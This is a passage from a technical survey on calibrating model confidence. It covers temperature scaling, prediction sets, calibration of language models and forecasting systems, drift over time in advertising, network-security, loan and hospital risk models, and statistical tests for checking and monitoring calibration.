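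A fixed threshold needs more care than a ranking. *Lev-3B* (2026) notes that for two-option tasks scaling can change the decisions at every threshold except 0.5. With T = 2, a threshold of 0.90 has to move to 0.75 to accept the same answers. If it stays at 0.90, the system accepts only answers with a raw confidence of at least 0.988. The temperature doesn't matter if an engineer finds the threshold on labelled data, by looking for the point where errors stay under 10%, because the system will then accept the same answers with or without scaling. It does matter if the engineer derives the threshold from costs, for example by answering only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%, because that rule uses the confidence as the chance of being right.

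Scores computed from the whole distribution, such as an average rating, can also get worse after scaling, as Yan and Guo's ordinal error did.

### Prediction sets

A classifier can return a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, instead of a single label with a confidence. Conformal prediction builds these sets by scoring each possible label based on the model's probabilities, then finding the threshold that would have included the right label for about 90% of a labelled sample. For each new input, the set includes every label within that threshold. The 90% rate holds on average for new inputs from the same source, however badly calibrated the model is.

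Dabah and Tirer measured what temperature scaling does to the sets. They used three methods. LAC includes every label whose probability is above a cutoff. APS adds labels from the most probable downwards until their total probability reaches a threshold, and RAPS does the same with a penalty on long sets. The table gives the average number of labels per set before and after scaling, at a 90% rate. The last column gives, for APS, the average distance from 90% coverage in the worst-served 5% of classes:

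| Dataset and network | Fitted T | LAC | APS | RAPS | Class gap with APS, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.227 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.524 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 1.469 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 2.98 → 4.27 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.761 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 | 5.0 → 2.4 |

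Overall coverage stayed within 0.1 points of 90% in every case, but the temperature that gave the best calibration made the APS sets up to about 75% larger. On CIFAR-10, where the networks were right about 95% of the time, the sets had little room to grow.

A small example shows why better-calibrated probabilities can produce larger sets. Suppose a hard image with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 determines the APS threshold, and its correct label is the third, so the threshold is the sum of the first three, 0.90. A typical image with probabilities 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 then gets a set of one label. Scaling by T = 2 lowers the threshold to 0.84 and the typical image's top probability much further, to 0.67. Its first two labels now total 0.83, just below the threshold, so the set grows to three. Dabah and Tirer prove that the threshold always falls as T rises above 1, and give a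 partly heuristic argument for why typical images lose more than the hard images that set the threshold.

Larger sets have the benefit of more even coverage across classes. Dabah and Tirer therefore recommend two temperatures, one for the confidence that users see and another for building the sets, with the second chosen by weighing set size against even coverage. Their evidence is consistent across three datasets and two target rates, but all of it comes from image classifiers. The threshold depends on the temperature used to build the sets, so anyone who changes that temperature has to recompute the threshold or lose the coverage guarantee.

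### Confidence in one answer or in the model

A language model that samples its words can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* therefore distinguishes two kinds of calibration. Response calibration compares confidence with whether a particular answer is right. Capability calibration compares it with μ, the share of right answers the model would give if it answered the question repeatedly. The researchers estimate μ from 100 samples.

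They prove that the two Brier scores are related by

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{capability}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Brier}_{\text{response}}\bigr] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$$

If a model solves a question 60% of the time and reports 0.6, its capability score is a perfect zero, while its response score averages 0.24. That 0.24 is the variance in correctness across answers, which does not depend on the reported confidence. So if the confidence is based on the question alone, the same temperature minimises both scores in expectation, and sampling more answers per question only makes the fit less noisy.

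When confidence depends on the answer as well as the question, the best temperature for predicting whether an answer is correct differs from the best one for estimating the model's chance of solving the question. Suppose the model solves every question 60% of the time, and a checker reads each answer and gives it a calibrated confidence of either 0.9 or 0.2. These numbers are already correct as confidence in the answers, so the best temperature is 1. As estimates of the chance of solving the question, they should all be 0.6, and the best single temperature by log loss is about 13.5.

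The difference between judging one response and estimating the success rate matters most when a system can try again. With a success rate of μ per attempt, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. A question that the model solves only 10% of the time is almost certain to yield a right answer in 64 attempts. But if the one response judged is wrong, a perfect judge gives it a confidence of zero, and using zero as μ predicts that every attempt will fail. For Qwen3-8B on 500 competition maths problems, predictions from perfect knowledge of a single response had a mean squared error of 0.154 at 64 attempts, compared with 0.013 for a small network trained to estimate μ from the model's internal state.

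Judging by single responses rather than by capability made less difference when choosing between confidence methods. The choice could differ in six of 21 combinations of model and dataset. For gpt-oss-20b, the chance of a different choice was at most 12.3%.

Lamb and colleagues use another target, confidence in the meaning of an answer, which they measure by the share of samples that agree. A temperature that calibrates the probability of each token may not calibrate that share.

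### Sampling temperature

Sampling temperature changes some of these quantities and barely affects others. In the forecasting sweep from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, mean stated confidence and accuracy (about 37%) barely changed at temperatures up to 1.6. Agreement among ten repeated answers fell steadily from 66% to 30% over the whole range, and the average number of different answers per question rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Above 1.6, the model began to produce malformed answers, and by 2.0 accuracy had dropped to 33%.

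The same correction for stated confidence would probably have worked up to 1.6, because the average gap stayed close to 13 points. A correction for agreement would have needed re-tuning. Assuming the most common answer was right about as often as a single answer, agreement went from nearly 30 points overconfident at the lowest setting to slightly underconfident at the highest. Majority answers are often somewhat more accurate than single ones, which would shift both figures towards underconfidence without changing the difference between them much.

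Most Brier scores in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* also stayed steady across sampling temperatures, but for gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, the Brier score of stated confidence worsened from 0.120 at temperature 1.0 to 0.186 at 0.25. Part of this increase occurs because lower temperatures push each question's success rate towards 0 or 1, which makes the rate harder to match. The score for a baseline of random guesses also rose, by 0.025, which suggests that this effect explains less than half of the increase.

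### Which changes call for a refit

| Change | New temperature? | What else to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From log loss to the Brier score or ECE | Only if the fitted values differ noticeably | Check for groups with opposite errors |
| To AUROC or the coverage–error trade-off | No, with two options; rarely worthwhile with more | Improve the ranking with information about the input |
| To a threshold found on labelled data | No | Move the threshold whenever T changes |
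| To a threshold derived from costs | Yes, if the current T leaves confidence near the threshold miscalibrated | Check calibration close to the threshold |
| To LAC prediction sets | No | Recompute the cutoff whenever T changes |
| To APS or RAPS prediction sets | Yes, a separate one | Weigh set size against even coverage |
| From one answer to the chance of solving the question | Yes, if confidence depends on the answer | Label several samples per question |
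| From token-level confidence to agreement in meaning | Yes | Fit on the agreement measure itself |
| New sampling temperature, stated confidence | Often not | Check a labelled sample at the new setting |
| New sampling temperature, agreement | Yes | Keep the number of samples fixed |

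## Records of forecasting and deployed systems over time

Several forecasting systems apply one correction to every forecast, even though the people who run them can't choose how next month's questions will differ from last month's. Here confidence means the probability of an event, so a forecast of 10% is as extreme as one of 90%.

### One coefficient for every forecast

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten runs of a language model, OpenAI's o3 by default, search the news separately, and each gives a probability for the event. A supervising model looks into their disagreements, and a final step pushes the combined forecast away from 50%.

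The team uses that last step because they think language models hedge, for example by forecasting 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. They think this probably comes from training on human preferences, and they found that changing the prompt did little to reduce it. In one of their examples, o3 was asked whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive another month, and it lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns, which is clearly hedging. Another example is weaker. o3 gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month, but the index had risen in about 61% of past months, so that forecast may have been right.

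The correction multiplies the log odds by a coefficient a:

$$\hat p = \frac{p^{a}}{p^{a}+(1-p)^{a}} = \sigma\!\left(a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

This is Platt scaling without an intercept. Alur and colleagues use a = √3, about 1.73, which corresponds to T = 0.58. This coefficient raises 60% to 67%, 70% to 81% and 85% to 95%, and lowers 40% to 33%. It makes a smaller correction than their own illustration requires, where turning 60% back into 85% would take a coefficient of 4.3.

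They did not fit this coefficient. They took it from a 2022 paper by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining experts' forecasts, to avoid overfitting their benchmarks. They then compared it with fitted corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems. The table gives Brier scores, where the uncorrected average of the ten runs scored 0.1140:

| Correction | Coefficient fixed at √3 | Fitted on the other questions in the benchmark | Fitted on a different benchmark |
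| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The borrowed constant, √3, did almost as well as a coefficient fitted to the benchmark itself. A coefficient fitted on another benchmark captured only about half of the possible gain. The gain from √3 was 0.0064, which moved the system from slightly behind the median of a panel of expert human forecasters (0.1110) to slightly ahead of it, although that final lead could be due to chance.

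The human experts' forecasts cast doubt on preference training as the main cause of the hedging, because their medians would also have scored better after the same kind of correction, with a best coefficient of 1.72. Preference training also tends to make models overconfident on exam questions, which is the opposite error. Combining forecasts can produce the same caution. Suppose two forecasters start from 50%, find independent pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 80%. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds, 4 to 1 by 4 to 1, and arrive at 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80%. The ten runs share much of their evidence, so the effect would be weaker, but it could still explain part of the gain.

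Using one coefficient for all questions is also a compromise between kinds of question. Moving a forecast from 70% to 81% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The benchmark result is an average, so it doesn't show whether every kind of question meets that condition. The benchmark's forecasts also all start on the same date in July 2024, so the result can't show how long √3 would remain a good choice.

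### Offsets for different sources of questions

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested whether questions from different sources need different corrections, using two later rounds of ForecastBench dated 26 October and 9 November 2025. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. It generates others from databases of share prices, economic statistics or armed conflicts, such as whether a share price will be higher in 30 days.

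Murphy compared ordinary Platt scaling with a version that adds an offset δ_s for each source s:

$$\hat p = \sigma\!\left(a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b + \delta_s\right)$$

A penalty on the squared offsets keeps them small unless the data clearly support larger ones. Some such penalty is necessary because all ten questions from one source, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, resolved to "no", so without a penalty the best offset for that source would be minus infinity.

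The results for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, were preliminary. They use the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), so higher is better. Around an index of 70, a one-point gain lowers the Brier score by about 0.006.

| Kimi K2.5 | Gain from ordinary Platt scaling | Gain with offsets per source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market prices in the prompt | +0.72 | +0.98 |
| No market prices | +1.48 | +1.80 |

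Most of the gain came from the shared slope and intercept, and the offsets added only about 0.3 points. Calibration had less to correct when the prompt included the market price, because that price was already a good forecast. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no statistically significant overall gain from calibration.

Even the small gains may be overstated. Murphy fitted the correction for each forecast on all the other forecasts, which could include forecasts on the same question at another horizon. The correction for a 30-day share price forecast could therefore use the 7-day outcome. Murphy notes that this design doesn't show how well the correction would work on unseen questions.

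The Bridgewater system gained from a fixed coefficient, but Gemini gained little, possibly because its forecasts are less hedged than o3's. Another possible reason is that Murphy's main set-up averaged log odds instead of probabilities, which already gives more extreme forecasts when the runs disagree. For example, forecasts of 60% and 95% average to 78% as probabilities and to 84% as log odds.

The offsets may also be the wrong correction for the errors that differ between sources. Murphy describes the model as overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from DBnomics, an economic database. An offset moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction, which helps if its events happen more or less often than predicted. If one source's forecasts are too extreme and another's are too close to 50%, each source needs its own slope. Questions about share prices probably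 need a much lower slope than the rest, because every method Murphy compared performed at chance on them. A correction that raises an uninformative forecast from 60% to 67% makes it worse.

The forecasting platform Metaculus reported a larger gain for the bots that compete in its tournaments. Over the first two quarters of 2025, Platt scaling improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, both well beyond what chance would explain. This is good evidence that the bots were miscalibrated in a way that a simple correction can reduce, but each figure covers both quarters together, so neither is evidence that the correction lasts. Testing that would require fitting the correction on the first quarter and scoring it on the second.

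### What can change between the fit and its use

Time-ordered tests also exist for other kinds of predictor, and their results are easier to interpret if we separate three kinds of change. The mix of inputs may shift. The base rate may shift, which calls for a new intercept. The relation between input and outcome may also change, for example if the same visitor to the same web page becomes more or less likely to click on an advertisement.

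A change in the input mix can be detected without labels, but confirming the other changes requires outcomes. A higher overall click rate alone is not enough to tell which change occurred, because any of them could cause it.

Testing on randomly held-out data can hide calibration error that appears on later data. *VX-One* (Santillana, 2026) trained models to recognize attacks in recorded network traffic. When five days of recordings were split randomly, the supervised models had an ECE of at most 0.001. When the models were trained on the earlier days and tested on the last day, their ECE rose to between 0.39 and 0.45. The difference was smaller in advertising. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026) found that a logistic regression model's ECE was 38% to 45% lower on a random split than on the first day after its training period.

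### Ten days of advertising clicks

Liu used a public log of 40 million advertisement views from ten days in October 2014, 17% of which led to a click. Liu trained three models on five days of the log and tested their click predictions on each of the next four days. Liu then repeated this with the training period moved one day later, and ran both rounds three times with different random seeds.

Calibration error did not grow steadily with the age of the model. The table gives the average ECE of logistic regression, whose results hardly varied between seeds:

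| Training period | 1st day after | 2nd day | 3rd day | 4th day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21–25 October | 0.0091 | 0.0116 | 0.0082 | 0.0057 |
| 22–26 October | 0.0095 | 0.0099 | 0.0073 | 0.0107 |

The older model had its lowest error on its last day. On 28 and 29 October, which both versions predicted in full, the version with newer training data was less well calibrated.

Liu then refitted a correction for every test day, using data from the six hours before the predictions began. This is common in advertising, and it often helped, cutting ECE by as much as 61%. But it made ECE worse in 14 to 17 of the 48 combinations of model, day and correction method, depending on the seed. In the worst case, Platt scaling raised the ECE of logistic regression from 0.0054 to 0.0112.

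Each fit used more than 600,000 views, so a shortage of data can't explain this. The six hours were often unrepresentative of the following day. In the worst case, the model's predictions were 0.71 points too low in the evening hours used for the fit, so Platt scaling raised them. The next day, the uncorrected predictions were already 0.31 points too high, and the correction raised them further. Liu predicted harm whenever subtracting the average error in the fitting hours from the average error on the test day would leave a larger error. That rule classified 42 of the 48 cases correctly in one seed and 46 in another, but only 33 in the third. It also requires outcomes from the test day, so nobody could use it in time to prevent the harm.

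The number of hours in the fit mattered more than the number of views. The table covers the second to fourth days after training, which leaves 36 combinations per seed:

| Hours of data used for the fit | Median number of views | Combinations made worse, by seed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90,000 | 15–18 |
| 3 | 280,000 | 16–20 |
| 6 | 740,000 | 13–17 |
| 12 | 1.86 million | 3–5 |
| 24 | 3.83 million | 9–11 |

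When Liu thinned the 12-hour sample to the size of the 1-hour sample, the fit kept 88% of its advantage over the 1-hour fit. A sample spread over half a day therefore beat the same number of views from the last hour. The reason 24 hours did worse than 12 is less clear. Six-hour samples that ended six hours before the test day did better than the most recent ones, which suggests that the age of the data isn't the only reason. But those samples came from the afternoon and the most recent from the evening, so the effects of age and time of day can't be separated.

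Liu also tried to prevent harm by recalibrating only when ECE in the fitting hours exceeded a threshold. With the threshold chosen on the first training period, average ECE for the second was 0.0082, compared with 0.0081 with daily isotonic regression and 0.0083 with no correction. The calibration error in the last few hours did not predict the next day's well.

The study does not separate the kinds of change that could have caused the errors. The click rate moved between 15.2% and 18.2% from day to day, the fitting hours had different traffic from the full day, and visitors' behaviour may also have changed. The two training periods share most of their days, so they are not independent tests. The errors had little practical effect, since recalibration changed profit in a simulated auction by between −0.21% and +0.26%.

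### A new kind of attack

Much larger changes occurred in Santillana's network data. VX-One is a small neural network that estimates the probability that a network connection is part of an attack. The test used Friday's traffic from a week of recordings made in 2017, in two parts that the paper treats as successive days. The first part contains attacks that flood a server with requests. The second contains port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for openings. The training data for this test had no port scans.

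On the flooding attacks, VX-One ranked connections almost perfectly, and an isotonic correction fitted on earlier data more than halved the Brier score, from 0.125 to 0.056. On the port scans its ranking was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.56, and earlier data helped very little:

| Correction for the port-scan traffic | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Original calibration | 0.539 |
| Refit on labels from the flooding attacks | 0.504 |
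| The true attack rate, 55.5%, for every connection | 0.247 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on the port-scan labels themselves | 0.178 |

Even after the refit, the forecasts were about twice as bad as giving every connection a probability of 50%. The last two rows need labels that would arrive too late, so they show what was possible in principle. (Santillana also reports an ECE for these corrections, but explains that it measured errors in yes-or-no decisions, so the Brier scores are the safer guide.)

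Methods that estimate a new base rate from unlabelled data also failed, putting the share of attacks at 4% or less when it was 55.5%. These methods assume that attacks look the same as before and have only become more or less common. Port scans violated that assumption because they look much like harmless traffic in the connection statistics available to the model.

Santillana then trained the network further on the labelled flooding attacks. AUROC on the port scans rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after one extra pass through the data and to 0.84 after two, then fell to 0.76 after four. The probabilities remained as far off as before. Correcting them would have required adding 8 to 13 to every logit, whereas a Platt correction fitted on the flooding attacks subtracted 0.3 to 0.7.

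Unlike the advertising log, these recordings are labeled by attack type, so we can identify the main change. Connections with features that had indicated harmless traffic were now often part of an attack, so the relation between input and outcome had changed. The attack rate also changed, but knowing the new rate would not have separated the scans from harmless traffic. The recordings cover one network and one abrupt change, so they show how badly an earlier fit can fail but not how often that happens.

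### Loans three years later

Lenders see slower changes and wait longer for outcomes. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on 134,804 loans issued in 2013 by LendingClub, an American lending platform, and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6% in the 2013 loans to 23.3% in the 2016 loans.

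The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, but their probabilities no longer matched the default rate. Adding the same constant to every logit, so that the mean prediction equalled the 2016 default rate, removed much of the mismatch. If only the base rate had changed, that constant would be about 0.50, which raises a 10% risk of default to 15% and a 30% risk to 41%.

Shoeibi and colleagues tested whether the relation between borrowers' features and defaults had changed. They trained more models on 2016 loans and compared them with the 2013 models on the same held-out 2016 loans. The new models were only slightly better, which is evidence against a large change in which features predict default. When the team artificially changed some outcomes to check how sensitive their tests were, the tests detected only the larger changes, so they could have missed a subtler shift.

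The constant's success doesn't explain why defaults rose. A weaker economy could have raised every borrower's risk by a similar factor, or LendingClub could have begun accepting borrowers who were riskier in ways that the data don't record. Either would leave the ranking largely intact and require a similar constant. Shoeibi and colleagues therefore conclude that the cause can't be identified from the public data. Their constant also depends on the 2016 outcomes, which a lender would not have when issuing the loans, so it could only have been used to diagnose the error afterward.

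### Clinical risk models over a decade

Medicine has longer records. Surgeons in many countries used the logistic EuroSCORE, a formula derived from European patients who had heart surgery in 1995, to predict the risk of dying in hospital. Hickey, Grant and colleagues reported in 2013 that, in England and Wales over the decade to 2011, the death rate fell from about 4% to under 3% while the average predicted risk rose from under 6% to over 7%. By the end, the formula predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred.

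Predicted risk rose while the death rate fell, which helps to identify what changed. The higher predictions mean that patients were older or sicker by the formula's measures, so the input mix had changed, and that alone would have raised the death rate. Since the rate fell, patients with the same recorded risk factors must have become less likely to die, most plausibly because surgery and care improved. Part of the rise in predicted risk could also reflect more thorough recording of risk factors, which would also change the actual risk associated with a given record.

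In a broader comparison published in 2017, Davis, Lasko and colleagues used 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals to build seven models of the risk of acute kidney injury, then tested them on each of the following nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but came to predict too many injuries. The excess grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. Calibration error went in one direction over these nine years, unlike in the ten days of advertising data.

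Davis and colleagues also examined the kinds of change separately and found that the growing overprediction was closely linked to a changing rate of kidney injury. The differences between models corresponded to changes in how strongly the risk factors predicted the injury. A new intercept can't correct the weight of a risk factor that has become more or less predictive.

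## How to check that a calibration transfers and when to re-tune

The advertising, loan and hospital records are easy to interpret because all their outcomes are known. Someone running a live system has much less information, often only a few hundred labelled answers, to judge whether an old correction still works.

### Record the set-up and hold out whole sources

Before fitting anything, an engineer should freeze and record whatever affects the confidence: the exact model version and numerical precision, the full prompt, and decoding settings such as sampling temperature and reasoning effort. The engineer should also record the metric, its binning rule and the rule for marking answers correct.

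It should also specify where the confidence comes from. Laya outputs two numbers, the probability of its top answer and a measure of how concentrated the whole distribution is. On the same 1,040 questions, their ECEs were 0.072 and 0.307, according to *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, so a correction for one would be wrong for the other. The wording of the request matters too. In the study that introduced the BAS score, Wu and colleagues found that asking a model for several candidate answers with probabilities, instead of one, could reduce overconfidence.

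The next step is to fit on some answers and test on others. If the set is small, the engineer can cross-fit by splitting the answers into five parts, fitting on four, applying the correction to the fifth, and repeating until every answer has a confidence from a fit that did not use it. A single split can still give a misleading ranking of methods. On Khan and Misri's first split, histogram binning had the lowest average ECE, at 0.059, but over ten splits Platt scaling was clearly best, at 0.046.

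A random split tests only pooled calibration on the same mix of inputs. To test transfer, the engineer has to hold out a whole source, topic or period. Khan and Misri did this, and their correction looked worse on the unseen set. Calibration can vary widely between sources. Wu and colleagues found ECEs near zero for large models on medical exam questions, but all twelve of their models had ECEs between 49% and 84% on SimpleQA's factual questions.

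For each held-out source, it helps to compare the transferred correction with no correction to see whether the transfer does harm. Comparing it with a correction cross-fitted on that source's own labels shows how much refitting could improve the results.

### Test the slope, the intercept and the gaps

The engineer can apply Cox's check to the corrected confidences on the held-out answers, fitting an intercept b as well as the slope a. If the correction still works, a is 1 and b is 0, apart from sampling error. A likelihood ratio test checks both together. The test statistic is twice the reduction in total log loss from fitting a and b to the corrected confidences. For a calibrated model, it exceeds 5.99 only about 5% of the time.

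*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) applied such a test to a network that separates photographs of vehicles from photographs of animals. The slope was 0.17 and the intercept −0.12, so a stated 99% probability of a vehicle should have been about 66%. With 10,000 images, random variation could not explain the difference.

A model can pass this test while being overconfident on one topic and underconfident on another, so the next check is the signed gap in each group. Even a perfectly calibrated model will show some gap. Its standard deviation in a group of n answers is

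$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

and about 95% of chance gaps lie within 1.96 of these either side of zero. Khan and Misri calculated a similar chance level for ECE by simulating right and wrong answers from the model's own confidences. The table shows both for Laya before correction. The chance ranges for the signed gap use each group's mean confidence, which makes them slightly too wide:

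| Question type | Answers | Signed gap | Chance range | ECE | Chance level of ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 5 options | 681 | −0.054 | ±0.036 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| 12 options | 270 | +0.225 | ±0.027 | 0.225 | 0.036 |
| Rating scale | 89 | +0.083 | ±0.098 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Yes or no | 25 | −0.117 | ±0.143 | 0.154 | 0.195 |

By both measures, the gaps in the two large groups are real, but the 12-point gap on yes-or-no questions could be due to chance. Twenty-five answers are too few to tell whether the yes-or-no questions are calibrated.

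With 20 groups, an average of one will fall outside its 95% range by chance, so the limit should be about 3 standard deviations instead of 1.96. The groups also have to be chosen before anyone looks at the errors, because choosing them by their errors will turn up gaps that are due to chance.

### Test whether groups need their own parameters

If some gaps are real, the engineer can refit the correction in each group and check whether the fitted values differ by more than their sampling error. Khan and Misri resampled their data to get 95% intervals for the multipliers. The interval was 0.64 to 0.82 for questions with 3 to 5 options and 3.59 to 4.54 for questions with 12. These intervals don't overlap, so the two types need different corrections. The interval for rating scales was 0.75 to 1.41, which includes 1 and so gives no reason to change anything.

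Such intervals cover only sampling error. The interval for 12 options excludes 2.25, the multiplier Khan and Misri got when they replaced the rounded zeros in their data differently.

In a very large sample, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. Separate parameters are therefore worth keeping only if they also improve log loss or the Brier score on held-out data, preferably from a source not used for fitting.

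### How many labelled answers to collect

Suppose 200 answers all have a confidence of 0.90, and the true inverse temperature β is 1. Each answer adds z²p(1−p) = 0.43 to the curvature of the log loss, which gives a standard error of

$$\text{SE}(\beta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.43}} \approx 0.11$$

The 95% interval for T then runs from about 0.83 to 1.27. If a second group of 200 answers also has a raw confidence of 0.90, its fitted β must differ from the first group's by about 0.27 for the difference to be significant. That is the difference between T = 1 and T = 1.37, or between corrected confidences of 90% and 83%.

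A slope and an intercept need more data, and they also need confidences that vary. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, give the variance of the slope:

$$\text{Var}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{E(W)}{E(W)\,E(Wz^2)-E(Wz)^2}, \qquad W = p(1-p)$$

If every answer has the same confidence, the denominator is zero and the slope and intercept cannot be estimated separately, however many answers there are. If half of the 200 answers are at 0.90 confidence and half at 0.60, the standard error of the slope is 0.22, compared with 0.15 for a temperature fitted alone.

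To detect a signed gap of size d with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of answers is roughly

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

At 80% accuracy, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 500 labelled answers, a 10-point gap about 125, and a 2-point gap more than 3,000. Each group needs its own labelled answers, so checking six topics for 5-point gaps takes about 3,000.

Medical statisticians often choose a sample size to get a narrow confidence interval rather than a significant test result. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that predicts whether patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Estimating its calibration slope to within 0.15 requires 949 patients, and to within 0.10 requires 2,137. They also simulated studies of a perfectly calibrated model with only 100 patients each. Among patients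 with a predicted risk of 90%, the apparent rate of the outcome ranged from about 60% to 100% across studies. A small study that finds no significant miscalibration is therefore weak evidence of calibration, and its confidence interval is more informative than its test result.

All these formulas assume independent answers. If the model answered each question several times, or if many questions share one passage, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of answers, and resampling should draw whole questions or passages instead of individual answers.

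The labels must also come from a random sample of all answers, including the confident ones. Many systems send only their least confident answers to a person for labeling, which leaves no labels for the confident answers that users receive.

### Monitoring as outcomes arrive

Repeating an ordinary test on a live system produces false alarms. An engineer who tests each day's fresh answers at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Monthly tests still give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Retesting all the accumulated data each time makes false alarms build up more slowly, but Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any such test will raise one if it runs for long enough.

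Waiting to test calibration can also hide errors. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives the example of a weather forecaster who plans to test her forecasts after a year. If they are biased one way for six months and the other way for the next six, the errors may cancel, and the test may miss both biases.

Their solution is to place a series of bets against the model. The engineer starts with a capital of 1 and, before each outcome, picks an alternative probability q to the model's confidence p. A right answer multiplies the capital by q/p, and a wrong one by (1−q)/(1−p). If p is correct, these factors, which statisticians call e-values, average exactly 1, so the capital is not expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the engineer checks. More generally, an alarm that sounds when the capital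 reaches 1/α has at most probability α of ever sounding falsely over the life of the system.

Suppose a model's stated confidence is 80% and the engineer bets that its true accuracy is 70%. Each right answer multiplies the capital by 0.875 and each wrong one by 1.5. If the true accuracy is 70%, the capital reaches 20 after about 110 answers. If it is 75%, the same bet takes about 2,500 answers, while a bet on 75% would take about 400. The right bet isn't known in advance, so Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022) use isotonic regression to learn it from past outcomes in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*. Their test can detect almost any miscalibration eventually, but in simulations it had less power than the standard fixed-sample test.

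*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses e-values to monitor a robot because its successive estimates depend on each other, which invalidates ordinary tests. E-values only require each forecast to be calibrated given what came before. The monitor raised an alarm in none of 20 simulated runs with mild drift, 3 of 20 with moderate drift and 9 of 20 with strong drift, so the absence of an alarm doesn't guarantee that the calibration still holds.

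Late outcomes are harder to handle. A forecaster who makes month-ahead forecasts every week issues the next ones before the first outcomes arrive. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that simply multiplying the factors is then not valid in general. It describes two remedies and warns of a severe loss of power.

All these tests treat any miscalibration as grounds for an alarm, but an engineer who already knows and accepts that a model is 3 points overconfident may want alarms only for changes. Farran's monitor detects changes by finding where each outcome falls within its forecast distribution and ranking that position among all the earlier ones. As long as nothing changes, every rank is equally likely, so the monitor can test for a change by betting against this. After an alarm, it also estimates when the change happened, so the engineer can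 tell which data to use for a refit. The signal fades as new observations join the comparison set, so a change the monitor misses early may go undetected. In Farran's simulations, the monitor was much slower to detect changes that affected only part of the input space. A shift in the mix of inputs could also trigger an alarm if the model's errors differ between groups.

Franck and colleagues use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from factory quality control. The engineer specifies a type of miscalibration to watch for, as a slope and an intercept. The chart adds up the evidence that the model is miscalibrated in this way rather than well calibrated. It resets to zero whenever the sum turns negative, so a long period of good calibration does not delay an alarm. A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, but its designer can choose how long it runs, on average, before that happens.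 The chart may suit a system where a false alarm requires only a few hours of labelling.

### What can be watched without labels

Labels are expensive, so many systems monitor signals that don't require them, such as the mix of topics, the distribution of confidences or the agreement between repeated answers. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) describes a method that tracks how spread out a model's next-word probabilities are. When the spread changes, the method briefly trains the model to bring its stated confidence closer to its own true-or-false judgment of the answer. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews a method that predicts calibration quality from summary statistics such as the average risk score.

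An engineer can use these signals to decide when to collect labels, but not to establish that a model is calibrated. Suppose a model answers questions about who holds various public offices. After an election, many of its answers become wrong, but the questions, answers and confidences stay the same, so no statistic computed from them can reveal the change. A large shift in the mix of topics, on the other hand, may not affect calibration. Comparing a model's stated confidence with its own true-or-false judgment cannot establish calibration either, because both may be wrong together.

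If only the mix of known groups has changed, Shimodaira's reweighting can update a pooled parameter without new labels. But checking that accuracy within the groups stayed the same requires new labels.

### Choosing the update

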